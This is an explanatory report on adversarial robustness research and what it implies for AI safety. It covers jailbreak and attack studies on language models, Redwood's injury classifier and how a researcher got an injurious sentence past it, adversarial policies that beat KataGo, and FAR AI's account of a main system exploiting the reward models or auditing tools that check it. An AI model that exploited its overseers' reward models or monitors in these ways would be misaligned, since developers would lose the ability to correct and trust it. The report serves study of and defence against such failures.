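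He held the post only briefly before OpenAI moved him, in July 2024, to research on AI reasoning, which is closer to making models more capable. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the new project very important, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Two other executives took over the team temporarily. Mądry later announced that he was leaving the company to work on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*.

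His position in late 2026 is harder to establish. In November, money.pl's *Nikt nie jest przygotowany* (2026) called him a professor at MIT, but its headline is about a Pole who has returned to OpenAI. That could mean Mądry or Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, whom the article also quotes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded Mądry's old team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

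Among Mądry's students, Aleksandar Makelov, second author of the 2017 paper on adversarial training, moved to interpretability. Two others, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, had worked on non-robust features and turned to tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. That research could help with safety, but it is also ordinary machine learning, so doing it doesn't necessarily mean a researcher has moved into AI safety.

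Zico Kolter, who had helped develop certified defenses at Carnegie Mellon, kept his university post when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He became chair of the board's safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release. By then he had worked on language models with his student Andy Zou, who led a 2023 study of automated jailbreaks. Kolter, Zou and their colleague Matt Fredrikson founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests models for such weaknesses. Before he became known for attacks, Zou had worked with the AI safety researchers Hendrycks and Steinhardt as a student at Berkeley.

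Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson helped create the bird-or-bicycle contest in 2018, and both ended up at Anthropic. Brown went to OpenAI and was first author of the paper on GPT-3, the language model that succeeded GPT-2. EA Crux Project's *Dan Hendrycks* lists Brown as one of Anthropic's seven founders, along with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two authors listed on "Concrete Problems". Olsson went to Open Philanthropy, where she handled robustness grants, and then to Anthropic, where she led a study of how language models pick up patterns from their prompts.

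Whether Brown "moved into AI safety" depends on one's view of Anthropic. Its founders see building leading models as part of making AI safe, while critics say the company speeds up a race that it warns is dangerous. Olsson's case is simpler because interpretability research is a recognised part of AI safety, regardless of who funds it.

### People who stayed outside

Ian Goodfellow spoke at the 2017 workshop on aligned AI but does not appear to have taken a post in AI safety. He left Google for Apple in 2019 and joined DeepMind in 2022. Christian Szegedy became interested in getting AI to do mathematics and co-founded xAI in 2023. Battista Biggio remained a security researcher at Cagliari.

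Carlini met a more direct refusal in 2025, after he gave the keynote at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference. A cryptographer asked why he was trying to recruit people who hadn't caused the problem and wanted to get on with their proofs. Carlini admits he had no good answer. He also doesn't think researchers are interchangeable, and says that he, for example, would be little use in studying the economics of job losses.

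In September 2026, a wide divide still separated cybersecurity experts from people in AI safety, according to an OpenAI safety researcher whose view Forlini (2026) reports in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*. Robustness had by then been a shared subject for about ten years.

### How many moved?

No well-known survey tracks the careers of robustness researchers. The people described above can't show what share moved into AI safety, because this report includes them for having moved or for being famous. Carlini puts the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 9,000. If those papers had 5,000 different authors, which is only a guess, ten researchers who moved would be 0.2 percent of them. The true share must be higher, because that count misses people who moved without publicity, such as graduate students who took jobs on safety teams.

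One can do slightly better by choosing a group before looking at what became of its members. The authors of a paper are convenient for this, although the groups are tiny:

| Paper | Authors | Later work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", 2013 | 7 | Ilya Sutskever co-led an alignment team at OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence; Wojciech Zaremba led a 2025 study of robustness in language models |
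| "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples", 2018 | 6 | Brown, Carlini and Olsson joined or founded Anthropic; Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |

Even on a generous definition, two of the seven researchers on the first paper and four of the six on the second moved into AI safety. The second group started closer to the field, since Christiano was already an alignment researcher and had helped design the contest around his own concerns. In the first group, Sutskever and Zaremba were both founders of OpenAI, and their later safety work is easier to trace to what that company was building than to a paper on image classifiers. Treating either paper as typical of the field would be badly misleading.

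The closest thing to a larger count of researchers is a count of papers. Carlini looked through the 2025 programme of the Conference on Language Modeling and judged that about 80 percent of the papers were about making language models better. He judged that about 20 percent were related to safety on a very generous reading, and about 10 percent on a less generous one. The split was about the same in 2024, so there was no sign of a rush into safety, at least at that conference.

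Even an accurate rate would not show that robustness research caused the moves. Interest in AI safety grew throughout machine learning as models improved, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI hired from every part of the field. John Schulman, for example, who co-authored both "Concrete Problems" and "Unsolved Problems", came from reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of robustness research, one would have to compare robustness researchers with similar people in fields such as image generation or translation, and count how many of each had moved by the same date.

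The cases are also not independent. Steinhardt advised Hendrycks, both worked with Zou, and Zou then studied under Kolter. Carlini, Brown, Olsson and Christiano had all worked on the same contest. These dozen careers may owe as much to a few people who were already concerned about advanced AI and good at finding collaborators as to the appeal of the research topic.

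## Did language models inherit the problem?

Several of the researchers who moved into AI safety now work on language models, which have the same basic weakness. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that language models still fail on adversarial inputs after safety training. But these failures are harder to define, find and count in text than in images.

### What changes with text

An attacker can change an image's pixel values by tiny amounts, but can only change text by swapping whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The gradient roughly indicates which swap might help.

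Text is harder to attack than images because the gradient is a much poorer guide to which changes will work, not because there are more options to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, far fewer than the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures available to someone attacking a CIFAR-10 image under the usual cap on pixel changes.

This mostly makes testing less reliable. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working by hand still find inputs that cause worse failures than those found by automated searches. Someone testing an image classifier can run AutoAttack and get a fairly good estimate of its robust accuracy, but with a language model, a low failure rate may only mean that the search was weak.

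A language model's output is also harder to evaluate than an image classifier's. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so its mistakes are easy to count. A language model writes free text, and someone has to decide whether that text is harmful, a word with no formal definition. Early studies checked the answer for set phrases. Later ones used a second language model as the judge, which Rando and colleagues consider circular. People can find it hard to judge too, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

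Language models also have no natural equivalent of the norm bound. For images, the bound ensures that the original label is still correct after the attacker changes the picture. A dangerous answer is wrong whatever the user typed, so researchers usually let the attacker type anything, and some let the attacker retrain the model. Without a defined set of permitted inputs, nobody can offer the kind of proof that certified defenses provide for images.

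The problem might be easier for text in one respect, because a language model can simply never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must recognize guacamole but never call a cat guacamole. Rando's team doubts that this helps much, because the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what the model must never say, or to check that it never says it.

### Redwood's injury classifier

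Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in Berkeley, tried to make one narrow kind of failure almost impossible. Paul Christiano, who had argued for this kind of worst-case standard, proposed the project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used physical injury in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. Most people can recognize an injury in a story, but nobody can write a formula for one. The system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which nobody was injured.

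One language model, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A second, with 304 million weights, estimated the probability that each sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The team first trained this classifier on ordinary labelled snippets. It then attacked the classifier in three ways, adding the results to the training data each time:

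- Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier passed as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, which gave another 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904 more.

The team set the threshold at around 0.2 percent. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this hardly reduced the quality of the stories, because the first model could always generate another sentence. Human raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones.

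| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious snippets missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training doubled the time an attacker needed but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The random test was too small to detect much of a difference, even though people labelled 100,033 snippets for it. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340.

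Four months after announcing the results, Redwood Research published a much harsher assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The lab had aimed to build a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and wrote that it "fell well short of that target". It also regretted the overly positive tone of its first blog post. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent, low enough to pass.

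The lab had several explanations. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. It also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style of attack. Grosse's "adversarial" label for digits had failed for a similar reason.

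The choice of task was also a problem, because a small model can miss an injury when it doesn't understand the story. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. In Christiano's terms, these failures were benign. The lab wished it had picked a task where only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, so that a model could avoid it just by choosing not to cause it.

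Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because its own mistakes could explain the result. That seems fair, but the task was far simpler than anything a commercial chatbot does, and a capable team working on it full-time did not get close to its goal.

### The 2025 position papers

In February 2025 two groups warned that research on language models was repeating the mistakes of earlier research on images. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blamed researchers' goals. They argued that researchers had pursued better scores without agreeing on rigorous tests, and that the resulting defenses had contributed little measurable progress. They wanted researchers to split the problem into smaller parts that could be measured, reproduced and compared.

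Rando's group, which includes Carlini and Tramèr, was more pessimistic. It examined six research areas, including jailbreaks, tampering with training data and removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that almost all of them had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Fair comparisons can be impossible because companies change their models without announcing it. The group first called its paper "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", but by the 2026 version it had changed the title to claim that the field was making no progress.

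The group sees two good reasons to study attacks and wants each paper to state which applies. A researcher who wants to expose a real danger can work on a vague problem, as long as the potential harm is clear. One who wants to understand why models fail should pick a narrow, formal problem, like the one norm bounds once defined for images. This is a partial change of emphasis for Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 advice to move beyond norm bounds. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve the narrow problems, they have little hope of solving the broad ones.

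Schwinn's group promised to look back at its position after a year or more, but no retrospective appears to be public as of late 2026. Some of its members have since worked on the testing problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argued that small datasets and inconsistent methods sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks or defenses fairly. A shared software toolbox, *AdversariaLLM*, followed in November 2025.

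*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and others, 2026) examined 6,642 answers that four open models had given under attack and that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent. Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did only slightly better than guessing on average.

Some attacks make the errors worse. One of them generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one that looks most harmful to a judge. If the judge is occasionally wrong about harmless answers, a search that long will find those errors. The team therefore proposes a correction:

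corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged answers that are really harmful

If an attack has a reported success rate of 80 percent and people agree with 30 percent of the flagged successes, the corrected rate is 24 percent.

The near-chance result applies to difficult cases, since the sample left out every plain refusal that the first judge had recognized. The study still complicates the comparison with images, where testing mistakes usually made defenses look too strong. Here the judge's mistakes make attacks look too strong, so some models may be safer than their published scores suggest. Judging mistakes can also make defenses look too strong. Rando's team points out that a defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing everything the judge misses.

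### Do larger models resist better?

Gleave's lab, FAR AI, avoided the judging problem by going back to classification, where answers are clearly right or wrong. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their attacks could add a short string of tokens to a text but change nothing else.

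Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. An early account of the work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), reported that chance differences in training could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase.

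Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. The attacker can respond by searching for longer, so Howe and colleagues measured how much computation each side needed to hold the success rate at 2 percent. The results roughly follow a power law:

attack computation needed = k × (adversarial training computation)ˢ

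If s were 1, doubling the computation used for training would double the computation an attacker needs. For every model size the team studied, s was below 1. If s is 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Gleave added in his talk that defenders were also using orders of magnitude more computation than attackers in absolute terms. That comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because they train a model once, while the attacker's computation in these experiments is for a single text.

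The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking very large models would eventually take more resources than defending them. That is a long extrapolation from results on spam filters. The team also found a limit that more training may not fix. After training against adversarial strings at the end of a text, large models kept most of their robustness when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably did when it came at the beginning.

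### How much a failure costs

Most studies report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries, so a model that fails on the first try is rated as weak as one that fails on the ninth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the arithmetic operations an attacker needs before half of the attempts succeed. They borrow this better measure from computer security, where engineers rate a lock or a cipher by the work needed to break it.

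They applied this to Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives results, in trillions of operations, for the least compute-intensive of three attacks.

| Copy of the model | Operations to reach 50% success | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | 9.2 | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 | 50% |
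| After training on preferences between answers | 40.9 | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 25.7 | 90% |

The first stage made the model much harder to break, but later stages undid part of the gain. Developers normally release the final version, which here was far from the most robust. Safety training can have mixed effects too. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version trained for safety, two attacks succeeded less often against the safety-trained version, but the third attack's success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent.

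Larger models also take more computation to attack. The most computationally intensive attack needed 20 times as many operations to break a Qwen model with 7 billion weights as one with 0.5 billion. Most of that increase probably reflects the model's size rather than extra resistance, because running a model with 14 times the weights takes about 14 times the arithmetic. For the least intensive attack, the number of operations rose less than threefold.

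### The case for progress

Even Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones. Companies also no longer rely only on the model's own training. They use separate classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs, and the group agrees that such systems have clearly protected users. Redwood's project may help explain why a filter can work well. When false alarms matter little, a developer can set the threshold very low and reject a lot of harmless text to catch nearly everything harmful.

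If layers of defense are independent, their protection multiplies. An attack that gets past the model one time in ten and past a filter one time in ten gets past both one time in a hundred. But the layers are seldom independent, because an attacker can look for a single input that defeats all of them, as happened to combined detectors for images. In a recent study, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others got past 12 published defenses for language models by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90 percent for most of them. The defenses' designers had reported failure rates near zero.

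Layers also make a system harder for outsiders to study. An independent researcher who can't see the filters can't design a proper adaptive attack, so a company's good results may partly reflect secrecy.

Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should stop aiming for perfect robustness and try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. This suits fraud or spam, where an attacker has to succeed many times and make a profit, but it suits rare disasters less well. Rando's group thinks models may be improving on ordinary failures but sees barely any improvement in the worst case. As models become more capable, a single successful attack could do more damage, and the attacker may not have to bear the full cost of developing it. In one of Ehghaghi's experiments, inputs built against one open model still worked on a different model 15 percent of the time.

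## What does unsolved robustness say about aligning AI?

After more than a decade of research, people can still find inputs that fool the best image classifiers and language models. Researchers have drawn four main conclusions from this about aligning advanced AI. The first is that a system trained to score well on a model of human judgment will learn to exploit that model's errors. The second is that alignment researchers should avoid any goal that requires solving adversarial examples. The third is that making a system more capable does not make it robust, and the fourth is that a network may learn human values as imperfectly as it learns human concepts. Each conclusion rests on different evidence, so one can accept some and reject the rest.

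### Training against a learned reward

In his 2017 talk to alignment researchers, Goodfellow argued that anyone relying on alignment to guarantee safety would probably have to solve adversarial robustness first. He pointed out that an image classifier is already a small model of human preferences about how to label pictures. Searching for the picture that the classifier scores highest as an airplane may produce one that looks nothing like an airplane to a person.

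A system trained to maximize a learned reward carries out the same kind of search. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described this in 2016. The danger exists even if nobody attacks the reward model on purpose and the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Goodfellow also doubted safety proposals that depend on an AI system having low confidence in unfamiliar situations. Classifiers are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary pictures they label correctly, so such a system might fail to stop when it should.

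Later experience supports the main argument. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that reward models for language models still give high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the language model for straying too far from its original version. Human judges can be fooled too. In one case, training on their feedback produced a robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

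The main reply is that a reward model's errors do little harm unless something searches for them, and developers can limit the search. One way is to train a model to imitate people, sample N answers from it, and use the one that the reward model scores highest. Then:

chance of a catastrophic answer ≤ N × (chance that a single sample is catastrophic)

If one sample in a million is catastrophic and the reward model picks from N = 100 samples, the chance of a catastrophic answer is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds however bad the reward model is, because it can only pick from those samples. A system trained without limits against the same reward model might give a catastrophic answer every time.

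Limiting the search limits how good the answers can get. Pure imitation gives roughly human ability at best, and large values of N take too much computation. The bound also gets weaker as N grows, so a developer who wants much better answers has to rely more on the reward model.

Goodfellow's argument therefore holds for strong optimization against a fixed reward model, but not for every way of making AI safe. On one slide, he asked why his claim began with "if" and answered that people have different values, some have bad ones, and they can cooperate without being fully aligned. He suggested that principles such as low impact and reversibility might be easier to build on than a learned model of what people want. He also said that small perturbations were not the real problem, and that alignment researchers should study the inputs that a reward-maximizing system would reach.

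### Nine thousand papers on one problem

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini pointed out that the field had progressed slowly despite more than 9,000 papers in ten years on a task any five-year-old can do, such as telling a cat from guacamole. Researchers had a precise goal and could test a defense with the same gradient methods they used to train the model. Alignment researchers have a vaguer goal and no such test. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model.

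He therefore advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. One example is making sure that no input ever gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb.

His evidence included a chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which rose steadily until 2020 and then much more slowly. The best model's error rate still fell by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025.

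Researchers probably worked less on solving robustness than one would guess from the number of papers, since many papers did not propose defenses and many others proposed poorly tested ones. Carlini also suggested that the problem might have been too hard, because the attacker can see the whole model and change any pixel.

Many systems can tolerate some errors. FAR AI's analysis describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also gives 3 points for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker could use this flaw to delay the passengers but not to kill them. Tolerating such errors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the car would still be dangerous if an attacker could find a view of the road that made the reward model score a crash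 as an arrival.

Another reason Carlini studied attackers is that they give a good estimate of the worst case. If a determined attacker can't get a model to deceive its users, the model is very unlikely to do it by chance. But a model that an attacker can break may still rarely fail by chance. Suppose one input in a trillion makes a model fail. An attacker who can follow the gradient might find such an input in minutes, while a service that answers a billion ordinary requests a day would receive one about every three years. Successful attacks therefore exaggerate the danger from accidents, though not the danger from a system whose training rewards it for finding the failure.

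Carlini's advice is sound for anyone who wants a guarantee that covers every input, but it applies less to plans that limit the damage a system can do when it is fooled.

### Superhuman and still beatable

AI safety researchers often assumed that AI would become more robust as it became more capable. The board game Go was a good test of this because the best Go programs are far stronger than people and train against an opponent in every game, and because an attacker can only make legal moves.

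In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

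The team trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The team then added a rule about passing that blocked the trick, and trained a new attacker.

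The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

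Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the attacker. A Go expert on the team studied its games, copied the strategy by hand and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of Wu's defense and two other defenses. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced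 KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | A bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
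| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defenses failed against newly trained attackers. The attackers behind the 91 and 81 percent results needed only about 5 or 6 percent as much training computation as the programs they beat. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. The cause may be self-play training, since playing only against its own style gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

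The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist known ones. They suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

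More recent evidence from Go is anecdotal. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so this was ordinary good play, not an adversarial attack. A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports the remark, compares the weakness to adversarial examples in image recognition. Ke's remark matches what Wang's team found, but it is not a test result.

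One strong counterexample shows that superhuman average play does not guarantee robustness, but ability can still help. General training before the final task makes image classifiers more robust, for example, and programs trained to approximate unbeatable strategies, as in poker, may do better than those trained by self-play. Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, thinks enough adversarial training should eliminate attacks on language models that use strange strings of text, while attacks that persuade a model to play a role may get worse as models learn more misleading patterns from their data.

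### Learned concepts and learned values

KataGo's failure also bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world has natural categories which any capable learner will discover. Some alignment researchers hope this is true, because a powerful AI system should then end up with concepts much like ours. But KataGo had learned something that only resembled one of the most basic concepts in Go, whether an opponent can capture a group of stones.

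*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats this as evidence against the hypothesis, but describes two ways to interpret it. The mild interpretation is that KataGo has nearly the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training could fix. The worrying one is that it has so many errors that someone could always train a new attacker to exploit another. Tseng's results fall between these. New attacks kept working, but most used the same kind of ring, which looks more like one bug that is hard to fix than an endless series of different ones.

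Images provide more direct evidence, since classifiers learn non-robust features that people don't notice. Networks also learn patterns that people notice but would never consider part of a concept. Goodfellow showed pictures from an image generator that drew cats surrounded by floating symbols, presumably because so many cat photos online have captions. If a network can learn "cat" this way, it might learn "fair" or "harmful" in a way that matches human judgment in ordinary cases but not in strange ones.

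Larger models may come closer to human concepts. In 2023 a Google team tested a vision transformer with 22 billion weights on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The model went by shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks and about 96 percent for people. But the test measures agreement with people on only one kind of odd picture, and a model that relies on shape can still have adversarial examples. It's also unclear how much of the change came from size alone.

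Values would also be harder to correct than image labels, because a slightly altered picture keeps its label, while a small change to a contract or business plan can ruin it. Trainers would therefore have to ask people about each altered case, which is slow, and people may misjudge very unusual cases.

Adversarial examples are therefore a good reason not to assume that a model shares our concepts just because it behaves well in ordinary situations. They are only weak evidence that a model will have harmful goals, since an image classifier has no goals, and a model that understood human values perfectly could still fail to act on them.

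### FAR AI's odds

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published in March 2023, combined the argument about learned rewards with the evidence from Go. FAR AI expected the helper models that train or check a main system to be vulnerable. The main system wouldn't need to be very sophisticated to exploit them, just as an attacker that loses to amateurs can beat KataGo. The table gives FAR AI's subjective ratings of the danger.

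| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting a model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

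Even an auditing tool becomes riskier to rely on if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes, because each attempt is another chance for the tool to miss a flaw.

FAR AI then estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness. It gave a 20 percent chance that they would solve it before transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35 percent chance that they never would. By these estimates, the first transformative systems have an 80 percent chance of being vulnerable.

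The 20 percent estimate uses a fairly low bar, since "solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could always trick an AI system into giving away 10 percent more in a trade. Under a stricter definition, the estimate would have to be lower.

The 45 percent reflects the money and automated research that transformative AI would bring to the problem. FAR AI compared the problem with cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but a standard adopted in 2001 is still secure in practice. The 35 percent reflects the possibility that attacks will keep improving as fast as defenses. People are not fully robust either, as the victims of cults show. The considerations on each side are reasonable, but the numbers remain personal judgments.

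One objection is that adversarial examples mostly reveal incompetence, and an incompetent system is unlikely to threaten humanity. FAR AI partly agreed, and took the failures as a sign that transformative AI might be further away. But in its main scenario, the danger comes from a capable main system that has learned the wrong goals because its helper was fooled into approving of them.

FAR AI was most hopeful about alignment methods that still work when some of the models are vulnerable. This is close to Carlini's advice to choose a problem that does not include adversarial examples. Developers could prevent the main system from querying the tools that audit it, and use several very different checks so that one might still detect a problem if others fail. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the latest helper. The helper would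 then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly, and a large difference between the old and new versions would suggest that the old one had been exploiting an error. Such a design still needs some components that developers can trust completely, but those could be much smaller and simpler than the whole system.

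## Was robustness a good way to build the AI safety field?

Even if alignment researchers should avoid relying on robustness, encouraging robustness research could have been worthwhile because it might bring people into AI safety. Dan Hendrycks made this case most fully in 2021. After releasing "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with his co-authors, he explained their strategy in a commentary for the Alignment Newsletter, most of whose readers already worked on alignment.

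### A third of the field

Hendrycks thought safety needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on it. He expected safer systems to come from a great many small improvements. A few "card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could not make them all. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.)

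He didn't expect philosophical arguments about alignment to win over everyone else, so he planned to offer interesting problems and make safety work prestigious. The paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because research agendas about AGI alone put off most academics. It only hinted at existential risk or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He was more open in the newsletter, where he linked each problem in the paper to existential risk.

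Hendrycks also thought that researchers who had learned to deal with existing risks would be easier to persuade about unfamiliar ones. He told the alignment community to stop excluding or sneering at people who worked on problems with both near-term and long-term uses, and gave work on adversaries as his example. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, he and his colleagues outlined a strategy for the whole community that called for trained staff to put safety measures into practice, a lasting research community, standard practices such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), and alliances between universities, companies and governments.

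A little evidence suggests that he judged his audience correctly. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety readings to 28 randomly selected authors from the three leading machine learning conferences. These researchers preferred technical pieces written for people like them to philosophical ones. But the pilot measured what people liked and agreed with, which may have little to do with what they work on afterwards. One reader of the results worried that gentler introductions might lead people to topics with less bearing on existential risk. Leaving the risk implicit does have this drawback, because someone who has never heard why robustness might matter for advanced AI has no reason to pick the version of the problem that is relevant to it.

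### Hendrycks's own ratings

The same appendix rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness got a two for importance. It got a one for neglectedness, which meant that it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and a two for tractability, which meant that researchers could expect steady progress but no easy gains.

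In 2022 Hendrycks discussed many of the same topics in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts for readers who already cared about existential risk. This time he gave robustness a three for importance, arguing that superintelligence can't be safe without very high reliability. The other two ratings stayed the same.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has the same ratings in a table of twelve problems. Ten of the twelve have the top mark for importance, so that column barely separates them. When the three marks are added together, robustness scores six out of nine, ahead of only transparency. Honest AI, aversion to power, moral decision-making and machine learning for cyberdefense all score eight.

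Adding up the ratings is crude, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that the ratings were not a strategy. If everyone chose the most neglected problem, it would soon be crowded, and a newcomer might achieve more on a popular problem with many well-defined projects. The ratings are therefore a weak reason for an experienced safety researcher to take up robustness, though a better one for a beginner.

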